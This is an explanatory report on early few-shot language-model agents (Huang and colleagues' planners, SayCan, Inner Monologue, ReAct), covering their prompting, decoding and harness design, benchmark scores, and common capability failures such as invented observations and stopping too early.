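# Early few-shot agents built on base language models and how they failed

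## Base models, few-shot prompts and the agent loop

A few-shot language-model agent is a program that gets a language model to act by having it continue a document. The document opens with a few written examples of someone working through a task, including their thoughts, their actions and the results. A new task follows in the same format. The model writes the next lines, and the program carries out the action they describe, such as a web search, a move in a text game or a step for a kitchen robot. Researchers built several influential few-shot agents in 2022. Some ran on models that had only been trained to continue text, and so had not been taught to use a search engine or to wait for its results. The agents still worked surprisingly often, and their failures tended to follow a few recognisable patterns.

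### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. One-step predictions are enough to give a probability to a text of any length, because the chain rule of probability splits the whole into a product. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, the paper behind the robot planner SayCan, start from this formula:

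p(w₀, w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × … × p(wₙ | w₀, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the sum of −log p(next token | earlier tokens) over the training text, which makes that text more probable under the model. The objective is the same for an encyclopedia entry, a line of code and a forum reply.

A *base model* has had this training and no later training to follow instructions or use tools. The most important base model in this history is Google's PaLM. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was pretrained with plain language modelling on 780 billion tokens from web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, source code and social media conversations.

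A program generates text from a model by picking one token, appending it, and requesting the next set of probabilities. The rule for picking is called the decoding method. Suppose the text so far ends with "Action 1:" and the model gives "Search" a probability of 0.6, "Lookup" 0.3 and "Finish" 0.1. Sampling draws at random in those proportions, so about three runs in ten would begin with "Lookup". A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, "Search" rises to about 0.78. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold.

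*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. It does not always produce the most probable text as a whole. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.6 of being "Search" and 0.3 of being "Lookup". If the most likely page title after "Search" has a probability of 0.4, and the most likely phrase after "Lookup" has 0.9, the full search action has a probability of 0.24 and the full lookup action 0.27. Greedy decoding still writes the search, because it chooses the first token before calculating the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

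Early agents used both sampling and greedy decoding. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) sampled several household plans for each task and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which mixes written thoughts with actions, used greedy decoding in its tests on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household.

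### Getting a task done with examples

A base model has no particular tendency to follow the instructions in a prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example of a prompt to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, the company's 175-billion-parameter base model, continues with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable continuation because a line that reads like an exercise often appears in a list of exercises. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model was guessing a pattern, as if the request "was text on a random webpage".

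Few-shot prompting exploits the same tendency. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) defined a version in which the prompt holds several solved cases, such as English sentences each followed by a French translation, and then one unsolved case. The most likely continuation is the missing translation. The model's parameters do not change, and everything specific to the task is in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example added and 71.2% with several.

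Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or merely recognises one it encountered in training. The answer matters less to an agent builder than one might expect, because either way the examples have to show both what to do and how to format the output. The format matters a lot once a program has to read that output.

The main drawback is the space that examples take up in the prompt. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, which left room for 10 to 100 short examples. A worked example of an agent runs to many lines, so agent prompts hold far fewer. Yao and colleagues wrote six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and found that more did not help. They used three for checking factual claims and two for each type of task in ALFWorld. They warned that tasks with many possible actions can need more demonstrations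 than fit in the model's input.

### The agent loop

An agent needs a program around the model, which this report calls the *harness*. The harness and the model between them extend a running text, the *transcript*, in a cycle of five steps:

1. The harness sends the model the prompt: the worked examples, the new task, and whatever the transcript already contains.
2. The model writes a continuation. Many harnesses cut it off with a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it.
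3. The harness parses the new text, looking for an action in the form that the examples used.
4. The tool or environment runs the action.
5. The harness appends the result, called the *observation*, to the transcript, and the cycle starts again.

The loop ends when the model writes a closing action or the harness reaches its step limit. The complete transcript of one attempt is called a *trajectory*.

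Here is a made-up trajectory, with the worked examples that would precede it left out. The bridge does not exist.

```
Question: In what year did Marrowford Bridge open?
Thought 1: I need to search Marrowford Bridge and find the year it opened.
Action 1: Search[Marrowford Bridge]
Observation 1: Marrowford Bridge is a stone road bridge over the River Ell. It opened in 1874, and the county widened it in 1931.
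Thought 2: The bridge opened in 1874, so the answer is 1874.
Action 2: Finish[1874]
```

A user supplied the question, the model wrote the thoughts and actions, and a search tool supplied the observation. On the second pass through the loop, the model received all of this as one string of tokens.

Yao and colleagues describe the agent loop in the notation of decision theory. The context at step t is the list of observations and actions so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the agent follows a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action in that context. In a few-shot agent that writes its actions as text, the policy is the language model itself. The probability of writing "Search[Marrowford Bridge]" is, by the chain rule, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the text before it.

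Three failures are common. The model may write Observation 1 itself, in place of the tool's reply. It may repeat Action 1 as Action 2 and Action 3. Or it may write something like "I would look the bridge up", which the harness cannot parse as an action.

### Which early agents ran on base models

The main designs appeared within ten months. In January 2022, Huang and colleagues had models write whole plans for household tasks from a single example plan, with no feedback from the environment. In April, SayCan chose each of a robot's steps from a fixed list of skills. In July, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added reports from the environment to the prompt, such as whether the last step had succeeded. In October, ReAct let the model write its thoughts and actions as free text.

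These papers often describe their models as "pre-trained" or "frozen". Both words mean that the researchers left the model's parameters unchanged, but the company behind the model may already have tuned it. By 2022 many companies had done so, and the table separates the tuned models from the untuned ones.

| Experiment | Language model | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Household plans (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Codex, GPT-3 | Base; GPT-3 version uncertain |
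| SayCan, April 2022 | FLAN | Instruction-tuned |
| SayCan, revised August 2022 | PaLM-540B | Base |
| *Inner Monologue*, tabletop robot arms | InstructGPT | Instruction-tuned |
| *Inner Monologue*, kitchen robot | PaLM | Base |
| ReAct, main results | PaLM-540B | Base |
| ReAct, "GPT-3" results | text-davinci-002 | Instruction-tuned |

FLAN is the clearest case of an *instruction-tuned model*, a base model trained further to answer requests. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) made it by training LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, on more than 60 datasets they had rewritten as instructions. Ahn and colleagues used FLAN as SayCan's planner in the first version of their paper. They switched to PaLM-540B in the August revision and kept FLAN as a comparison, so only SayCan results from the PaLM runs are evidence about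 base models.

The name "GPT-3" is more likely to mislead. It first referred to a base model, which OpenAI then tuned on demonstrations and rankings that people had written, calling the tuned versions InstructGPT. On 27 January 2022, after offering these versions as a trial for over a year, OpenAI announced that they were now the default on its paid service. Tuning leaves the architecture unchanged, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, so a model's size does not show which version it is. The first row of the table is therefore uncertain, because Huang and colleagues identify their GPT-3 models by size, at 13 and 175 billion parameters. Judging by the date, they more likely used the original base models.

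*ReAct* describes its extra experiments as "GPT-3" results and cites the 2020 paper on the base model, so a reader could easily miss that they used a tuned model. The appendix gives the exact version as text-davinci-002. OpenAI had tuned that model on human feedback data, although by a somewhat different method from the published one, as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains, and later listed it as GPT-3.5. The similarly named davinci-002 is a later replacement for the GPT-3 base models and has had no training in following instructions.

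The instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 scored higher than the base model PaLM-540B on both HotpotQA and ALFWorld. It gave exact answers to 30.8% of 500 HotpotQA questions, against 29.4% for PaLM-540B, and completed 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks, against 70.9%. Yao and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason. It may well be, but the two models also came from different companies and had different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

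Wei and colleagues ran a cleaner test, comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT, the base model they had tuned to make it. Without any examples in the prompt, FLAN did better on most datasets. But it beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or a paragraph, which is close to what a base model does anyway. The same tuning helped the largest models on unfamiliar kinds of task but hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer. So no fixed correction would turn a tuned model's results into an estimate for its base model.

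Evidence from tuned models is useful for understanding base models, but only indirectly. OpenAI said its tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is roughly right, much of what a tuned agent does, including its mistakes, probably comes from pretraining. But tuning can also remove or introduce failures, and it can certainly change how often they occur. A failure rate measured on text-davinci-002 or FLAN therefore applies only to that model, and the rate for its base model has to be measured separately.

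## Choosing actions from a fixed list: zero-shot planning and SayCan

A robot or a simulator has a limited set of actions, so a language model can write steps that it can't carry out. Huang and colleagues had a model write each step as free text, then replaced the step with the closest action their simulator allowed. SayCan's harness instead went through a fixed list of skills and used the model only to compute the probability of each one as the next line of text.

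### Fixing a plan as the model writes it

Huang and colleagues worked in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 basic actions such as walking and opening. They used a collection of 292 tasks with plans written by crowd workers, holding back 88 for testing and taking their prompt examples from the other 204. Each prompt contained one task with its plan, followed by the name of a new task, such as "Get glass of milk". They called this "zero-shot" planning because the model had not been trained on the tasks, though the prompt contained an example.

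Ten annotators per model judged correctness, meaning whether the written steps would complete the task. The VirtualHome simulator separately checked executability, meaning whether the plan could run at all. Every step had to name an action and an object that VirtualHome recognised, and its preconditions had to hold. For example, an agent cannot take milk out of a closed fridge.

| Planner | Executable | Judged correct |
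|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, with the repair | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex 12B, free text | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex 12B, with the repair | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned on VirtualHome plans | 66.1% | 64.9% |
| Crowd workers | 100% | 70.1% |

On its own, the largest GPT-3 model wrote good plans, but the simulator could almost never run them. Its plans scored higher on correctness than the crowd workers' plans, though the comparison is not quite fair because the workers had to build theirs in a graphical tool limited to the simulator's vocabulary, while GPT-3 could use any words.

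A person would have understood many of the steps that VirtualHome rejected. "I first walk to the bedroom" does not fit the template "walk to" plus a place. "Microwave the chocolate milk" uses a verb and an object that the simulator lacks. "Open TV" should be "switch on TV".

The repair starts from a list of every allowed combination of action and object, 47,522 in all. A second, smaller language model turns each of them into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. At each step the planning model writes several candidate lines, and the harness picks the allowed action *a* with the highest score:

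score(a) = max over â of [ C(â, a) + β × P(â) ]

Here â is a candidate line, C is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, P is the candidate's average log-probability per token, and β is the weight given to P. The harness replaces the model's own line in the transcript with the chosen action, and the model continues from there. Planning stops if no allowed action scores above a threshold, or if more than half of the candidates are empty. For the prompt's example, the harness uses the known task whose name is most similar to the new task's name.

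GPT-3's plans were executable more often when it continued from each corrected line. When the harness mapped the steps only after the whole plan was finished, executability fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. Huang and colleagues point out that errors compound when nothing corrects the plan along the way. The prompt probably contributes too, because once several lines are in the simulator's wording, a model that continues text is more likely to write the next one the same way.

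With the mapping, correctness fell by 12 points for GPT-3 and 10 for Codex. The standard errors on these ratings are between 5 and 8 points, so neither drop is conclusive by itself, but Huang and colleagues also found specific causes. The mapping handled compound steps badly, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", because no single action matches them. Some plans also ended too soon, partly because VirtualHome had no action close to a step they needed. GPT-3's average plan shrank from 9.7 steps to 7.4. High executability can also be misleading, because small models often achieved it by copying the example plan.

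This planner's prompt also included no information about the particular home, so the model could not tell whether the milk was in the fridge or already on the table.

### How SayCan picks a step

SayCan's robot worked in an office kitchen, where the right plan depends on the situation. "Bring me an apple" requires different steps if the robot is already holding one. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave each skill a short label such as "pick up the apple", a program that carries it out, and an *affordance score*, which estimates how likely the robot is to complete the skill from its current state. They defined 551 skills and used the ones that worked well enough to combine into longer tasks.

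The loop runs as follows:

1. The harness builds a prompt from 17 worked examples and the user's request. The examples are in the form of a dialogue, in which a person asks how the robot would do something and the robot answers with numbered steps.
2. For every skill on the list, the language model returns the probability that the skill's label comes next in the robot's answer.
3. A separate scoring function gives the affordance score of every skill in the current state.
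4. The harness multiplies the two numbers for each skill and picks the skill with the highest product.
5. The robot runs that skill, and the harness appends its label to the answer as the next numbered step.
6. The cycle repeats until the winning label is "done".

As a formula, the chosen skill is

π* = argmax over π of p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) × p(ℓ_π | i)

where ℓ_π is the label of skill π, i is the instruction together with the steps so far, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and c_π means that the skill succeeds. The first factor is the affordance score and the second is the language model's score.

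Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that a skill helps with the task with probability p(ℓ_π | i) if it succeeds and does nothing for the task if it fails. The chance that a skill helps is then its chance of success multiplied by p(ℓ_π | i).

The assumption about p(ℓ_π | i) is strong. The model provides the probability that a string comes next in a document, which is not the same as the probability that a step is right. In a prompt full of sensible robot plans the two should be closely related, but wording also affects the score. Ahn and colleagues found that a mismatch between "a" and "an" could cause problems, and that a prompt whose examples were all about apples would distort the scores for apples.

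Here is an illustration with three skills and made-up numbers. The user has spilled a drink, and there is no sponge within reach.

| Skill label | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| "done" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

"Pick up the sponge" has the highest language score, but the robot cannot do that yet. "Find a sponge" has the highest product, so the robot drives to the sponge and the harness adds "1. find a sponge" to the answer. On the next pass, "pick up the sponge" might have a language score of 0.60 and an affordance score of 0.80, for a product of 0.48, which is easily the highest.

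SayCan computed affordance scores differently for different kinds of action. Ahn and colleagues trained a value function for picking things up by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that its output approximates the chance of success. They then rescaled it, because the raw values ran from about 0.2 when a pick was impossible to 0.5 when it succeeded. The score for driving somewhere depended on distance. They always gave putting an object down a score of 1.0, reasoning that the language model would already choose it only after a pick.

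SayCan gave "done" a fixed affordance score of 0.1. This low score let the robot stop when no skill was feasible, so "done" could mean that the task was complete or that the robot was stuck. The harness also blocked skills the robot had already completed, such as driving to a table it was standing at.

### Long and short labels

The language score of a label is the product of its token probabilities, so an extra token can only lower it. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.8. A three-token label then scores 0.51 and a six-token label scores 0.26, even though their tokens are equally likely. Huang and colleagues' per-token average avoids this penalty on longer labels.

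Ahn and colleagues describe no correction for length, and the code that Google released for a simulated tabletop robot does not include one. *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents* reproduces that code, which adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, converts the total back to a probability and multiplies it by the affordance score. The kitchen robot may have run different code.

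The effect is probably smaller than the arithmetic suggests. The later tokens of a label are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. For example, adding "can" after "pick up the coke" barely lowers the label's probability. Most skill labels are also about the same length. The obvious exception is "done", which is short, so a bias toward short labels would make the robot stop too soon.

SayCan tended to stop too soon on long tasks. Ahn and colleagues did not test whether label length caused this, but one of their results suggests that it was not the main cause. They ran 50 instructions through a text-only simulator with different numbers of examples in the prompt. With no examples, the model chose the right steps for just over half of the instructions but finished correctly with "done" for only 10%. A strong bias toward short labels should have made it choose "done" too readily. With all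 17 examples, both figures were 88%, so the examples seem to have mattered much more than label length.

The problem is worse when labels vary a lot. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, call the plain probability of a step a "rather poor scoring function" for this reason. In their system, KnowNo, the model writes several possible steps. The harness then labels these A to D, adds E for "an option not listed here", and compares the probabilities of the letters, which are each a single token. The letter scores also show when the model is unsure. Ren and colleagues set a threshold using 400 example scenarios, and if more than one option passes it, the robot asks a person to choose.

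Dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers, according to *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, an analysis of multiple-choice tests for language models.

### The kitchen tests

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that needed ten or more steps. They tested it in a real office kitchen and in a mock version of that kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills. Three people rated each attempt, and at least two had to agree for the plan to count as correct or the task as done.

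| System | Correct plan | Task carried out |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan with PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan with PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| PaLM's language scores, without affordances | 67% | – |
| PaLM writing freely, each step matched to the nearest skill | 74% | – |
| SayCan with FLAN | 70% | 61% |

The affordance scores clearly helped. Going by the results for each type of instruction, SayCan planned 17 more of the 101 instructions correctly with them than without them. Five of those 17 came from 11 instructions that tested whether the plan fitted the robot's situation, for example by asking it to put a can on the counter when it was already holding the can. SayCan planned 7 of these 11 correctly, and the version without affordances planned only 2. On instructions that spelled out each step, the two versions did equally well.

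Scoring labels was not clearly better in itself than free writing. Without affordances, picking the label with the highest language score gave 67% correct plans, compared with 74% when PaLM wrote its own steps and these were matched to skills afterwards. The free-writing version is close to Huang and colleagues' method, although it used a different embedding model to match the steps. The main benefit of scoring may be that it produces a number for every skill, which the harness can combine with the affordance scores.

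The FLAN result is weak evidence about instruction tuning, because PaLM-540B is about four times as large and had different training data. Size does not fully explain the difference, though, since a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM planned 72% of the instructions correctly when writing freely and the 137-billion-parameter FLAN only 43%. Restricting the choice of actions seems to help weaker planners more. SayCan's scoring and affordances together raised FLAN from 43% to 70%, but PaLM-540B only from 74% to 84%.

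Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the main system's planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores, though this split is rough because there were only about 16 faulty plans. SayCan did badly on long tasks, planning 73% of them correctly and carrying out 47%, mostly because the language model chose "done" too early. For instance, when asked for two objects, the robot might bring one and stop. In one successful run, the system nearly chose "done" after the robot had delivered the first of two cans, but the low affordance score for "done" kept the robot going.

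The planner also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", and with indirect descriptions such as drinks with caffeine. Ahn and colleagues improved this by letting the model write a sentence of explanation before scoring began. For example, the model might write that the user wants a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, so it will bring the lime soda. The harness keeps this sentence in the prompt while it scores the skills, so "find a lime soda" becomes the natural next step. Ahn and colleagues show several successful examples but give no success rate.

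### What a fixed list prevents and what it costs

SayCan's design rules out two of the three common failures of early agents. The model cannot produce an action that the harness is unable to read, or invent an observation, because it only assigns probabilities to strings that the harness supplies. Google's *Towards Helpful Robots* presents this restriction as a safety benefit, and adds that a user can look at the two scores separately to see why the robot chose a step.

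A planner limited to valid steps can still choose the wrong ones. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested a planner that chose skills by language score, without affordance scores, on household tasks in two simulators. The best of the main models was text-davinci-003, another instruction-tuned model under the GPT-3 name, and it completed only 21% of one set of 208 tasks. In about 60% of its failures it picked the wrong action or object, such as a pan instead of a pot. In another 22% it failed to account for the physical situation, for example by reaching for something inside a closed drawer. Affordance scores might have caught many of these physical errors, but probably not most of the others.

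Choi and colleagues also compared several base models with versions tuned on instructions or chat, and the tuned versions did no better. This is some evidence that a base model works about as well for SayCan-style planning, at least when the prompt already contains good examples.

Scoring a whole list is also slow because the model has to evaluate every label before every step. *LLM-Planner* (2022) points out that this takes many more calls than having the model write a plan. Choi and colleagues instead used greedy decoding that allowed only tokens that could still lead to a skill on the list. This is faster, but a high-probability first token can still commit the model to a bad choice.

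The method also requires token probabilities from the model. Choi and colleagues could not test GPT-4 in the same way because OpenAI offered it only through a chat interface. An agent that acts by writing text does not have this problem because it needs only the text the model generates.

### Reporting back what happened

Another weakness of SayCan's transcript is that the harness adds "2. pick up the sponge" to the robot's answer whether or not the robot picked it up. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the text still reads as though the robot is holding it, and the most natural continuation is to bring it to the user. The affordance scores reflect the actual state of the kitchen and can sometimes prevent this mistake. But putting an object down always had an affordance of 1.0, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not easily recover when a skill fails despite a high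 score.

In the real kitchen, SayCan planned 81% of the instructions correctly but carried out only 60%, so roughly a quarter of the good plans failed during execution. The gap was wider when Ahn and colleagues added skills for using drawers. SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them, often because it didn't open the drawer far enough or close it completely.

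In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues noted that both earlier planners assumed each step succeeded. Their own planner received written reports between steps. After a report that the robot failed to pick up the sponge, the model is likely to write another attempt as the next line.

On the kitchen robot, which used the base model PaLM, SayCan succeeded in 30.8% of trials without this feedback. Reports of success or failure raised the success rate to 48.7%, and adding descriptions of the objects in view raised it to 60.4%. The last increase depended on human help, because people supplied the object descriptions. These averages include trials in which people deliberately disturbed the robot's work, so they are not comparable with the results on the 101 instructions.

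With a real robot arm at a table, success rose from 20% with the least feedback to 90% with the most. The planner in these tests was InstructGPT, which is instruction-tuned. Yao and colleagues later compared ReAct with the same style of feedback.

The planners in Huang, Xia and colleagues' experiments sometimes ignored the feedback. A report of failure changes the probabilities of the possible next steps, but the rest of the prompt also affects them, and the planner may still choose a step that makes sense only if the previous one had worked.

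## Writing thoughts and actions as free text: ReAct

SayCan's language model could only score labels that the harness supplied. In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in October 2022, the model writes each action itself, such as a search query or a command in a text game. It also writes thoughts, which are short notes on what it has found and what to do next. Yao and colleagues tested the method on quiz questions, fact checking, a household game and online shopping, mostly with the base model PaLM-540B.

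### Thoughts as actions

Yao and colleagues start with A, the set of actions that the environment can carry out, and add L, the set of all possible pieces of language. The agent's new action space is

Â = A ∪ L

An action from A, such as "Search[Marrowford Bridge]", goes to the environment, which returns an observation. An action from L is a thought. It does nothing outside the transcript and brings back no observation, so only the context changes:

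cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

Here cₜ is the context before the thought and âₜ is the thought itself.

A thought can still change what the agent does, because the model predicts each action from all the text before it. Suppose an agent in the household game has to put a clean knife on a countertop and has just picked up a dirty one. Without a thought, the model might give "go to countertop 1" a probability of 0.5 and "go to sinkbasin 1" 0.3, since the task mentions a countertop. If the model first writes that it needs to clean the knife at the sink, the probability of "go to sinkbasin 1" might rise to 0.9. With these made-up numbers, greedy decoding could pick the countertop without the thought and the sink with it.

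The thoughts in the prompts include splitting a question into parts, picking a date out of an article, suggesting a better search term, and working out that 1844 is earlier than 1989. A thought can contain anything, so learning from scratch which ones are useful would be very hard. ReAct avoids this by relying on a large model that has already learned to continue written reasoning.

The examples for question answering and fact checking have a thought before every action. Tasks in the game and the shop can take dozens of actions, so their examples include only occasional thoughts, and the model can write one at any point.

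### The Wikipedia agent

The agent for HotpotQA and for FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, has three actions:

- Search[title] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title. If there is no such page, it returns up to five similar titles.
- Lookup[text] returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the text, like the search function in a web browser.
- Finish[answer] submits the answer and ends the task.

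Better retrieval systems existed, but Yao and colleagues chose a weak one on purpose, so that the model would have to work out what to look for. They also withheld the supporting passages that come with each HotpotQA question.

They picked six training questions at random and wrote a trajectory for each by hand. The first question is about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient period of mountain building. The agent has to find the elevation of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. It searches for the orogeny, looks up "eastern sector" and finds the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a line saying that the name has two meanings, so the agent searches for "High Plains (United States)" and finds the elevation. In another example, a search finds no page and the agent picks a film from the list of similar titles. The prompt thus also shows the model how to recover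 from a bad search, at least when the fix is easy.

The FEVER prompt has one example for each possible verdict: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide.

The agent could take up to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, and longer limits did not help. Only 0.84% of the correct HotpotQA trajectories used all seven steps, and only 1.33% of the correct FEVER trajectories used all five.

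PaLM was not publicly available, but Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published the code for the experiments with text-davinci-002. On the first step for a HotpotQA question, the harness works like this:

1. It adds "Thought 1:" to the transcript and has the model write up to 100 tokens with greedy decoding.
2. Generation ends early if the model starts a new line with "Observation 1:".
3. The harness splits the new text into a thought and an action at the label "Action 1:".
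4. If it cannot find that label, it keeps the first line as the thought, adds "Action 1:" itself and calls the model again for one more line.
5. It runs the action and adds the thought, the action and Wikipedia's reply to the transcript.

The number in the labels goes up by one on each step. If the agent has not finished after seven steps, the harness submits an empty answer, which counts as wrong.

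The prompt in this code opens with a short instruction that explains the three actions. The HotpotQA prompt in the ReAct paper has only the examples, so text-davinci-002 may have had slightly more guidance than PaLM.

### Scores on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues made their comparison prompts by removing parts of the same examples. The "Act" prompt leaves out the thoughts. The chain-of-thought prompt keeps the reasoning but has no actions or observations, so the model must rely on what it learned in training. The direct prompt has only questions and answers. They also tested self-consistency, sampling 21 chains of thought at temperature 0.7 and taking the most common answer.

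| Method, with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Act | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Best system trained on the dataset | 67.5% | 89.5% |

Thoughts helped somewhat, as ReAct beat Act by about two points on both datasets. Wikipedia was less clearly useful, since on HotpotQA ReAct did slightly worse than both chain of thought and answering directly.

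On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because true and false claims may differ in only a small detail, so accurate retrieval matters more. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With chain of thought, PaLM accepted the date. The ReAct agent searched for the film, found that it came out in 2007 and rejected the claim.

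Searches could also fail to return the information the agent needed. To check the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, the agent searched for "Soyuz" and got an entry about the word itself. A search for "American space program" returned text that did not mention Soyuz. The agent answered that it lacked enough information, although the claim is false.

The best methods combined Wikipedia with the model's memory. In one, the harness used self-consistency whenever ReAct ran out of steps. In the other, it started with self-consistency and switched to ReAct if no answer won at least half of the samples. Both matched the score of 21-sample self-consistency with three to five samples. This suggests that searching Wikipedia and relying on the model's memory often failed on different questions.

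### What went wrong on HotpotQA

To find out why answers failed, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 trajectories by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each of ReAct and chain of thought. Each percentage below is a share of one method's correct answers or of its incorrect ones. The percentages for ReAct's incorrect answers add up to 99% because of rounding.

| Answer | What the label means | ReAct | Chain of thought |
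|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Correct | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Wrong | Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong | Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Wrong | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong | Right answer, but worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Weighting these shares by each method's accuracy gives rough estimates for all its answers. About 44% of chain-of-thought answers contained hallucinated reasoning or facts, compared with under 2% of ReAct answers. Reasoning errors were more common with ReAct, at about 34% of answers compared with 11% for chain of thought.

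Yao and colleagues blame ReAct's reasoning errors partly on its fixed format, which gives the model less freedom in how it reasons. These errors also include runs in which the model kept repeating earlier thoughts and actions. In one failure, the question listed nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared alongside them. The agent searched for the first person listed and then the second, though looking up the show's cast would have been a better plan.

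Failed searches were the other main problem specific to ReAct. An unhelpful result often disrupted the model's later reasoning, and the model had difficulty recovering.

Nearly 30% of the answers marked wrong for each method were not really wrong. The scoring code ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles such as "the", but otherwise the answer has to match the reference word for word. Some reference answers were also out of date. In one case, ReAct found the current size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created, and the scoring code marked its answer wrong.

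If these mismatches count as correct and the answers based on hallucinations count as wrong, ReAct scores about 47% and chain of thought about 45%. These estimates are based on about 50 trajectories per group and could easily be off by several points, but they suggest that chain of thought's small lead on HotpotQA means very little.

### What the 0% measures

ReAct gave PaLM fewer chances to make things up than chain of thought did. In a chain of thought, the model has to supply every fact itself, whereas the ReAct harness stopped the model before each observation and pasted in real text from Wikipedia. The 0% for hallucination therefore doesn't show that PaLM stopped making things up once it had a search tool.

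Yao's code confirms that the text-davinci-002 runs worked this way. The model's text ended before the observation label, and the tool supplied the text after it. The PaLM runs presumably did the same, since Wikipedia supplied their observations too. In this setup the model could not invent a search result, so the 0% is a result for the model and the harness together. It doesn't measure what PaLM would have written if the harness had let it continue.

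The model could still invent facts in its thoughts. When asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first, the agent searched for San Marco and got a result about a district of Venice, then searched for About Time and found no page. The model then wrote that About Time is a 2013 film, so San Marco must have come out first. The answer was correct, but neither search had returned anything about a board game. Yao and colleagues counted this among the 6% of correct answers that contained a hallucination. If the answer had been wrong, someone could reasonably have labelled the error either a hallucination or a failed search.

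The sample is also small, so finding no cases in about 50 trajectories is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. But the difference from 56% is far too large to be due to chance, and real observations are the most likely reason for it.

### Household tasks and shopping

In ALFWorld, the model writes one line at a time, and a line that starts with "think:" is a thought. Yao's harness sends thoughts to the game too, then replaces the game's reply with "OK.", the reply that follows each thought in the examples. Thoughts therefore use up some of the agent's 49 turns.

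Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories for each of six types of task, such as heating an object or finding two objects. Each prompt contained two of the three trajectories, in either order, which gave six possible prompts per type. The test set had 134 games.

| Method | Average of six prompts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Act | – | 45% |
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |
| ReAct with *Inner Monologue*-style thoughts | 48% | 53% |
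| BUTLER, trained by imitation | – | 37% |

BUTLER learned from about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, so ReAct's results from two examples are impressive. But the 71% is the best of six results on the test games themselves, so it is generous. The average of 57% is a better guide to what a new user could expect. The worst result was 48%, so the choice and order of two examples could change the score by 23 points.

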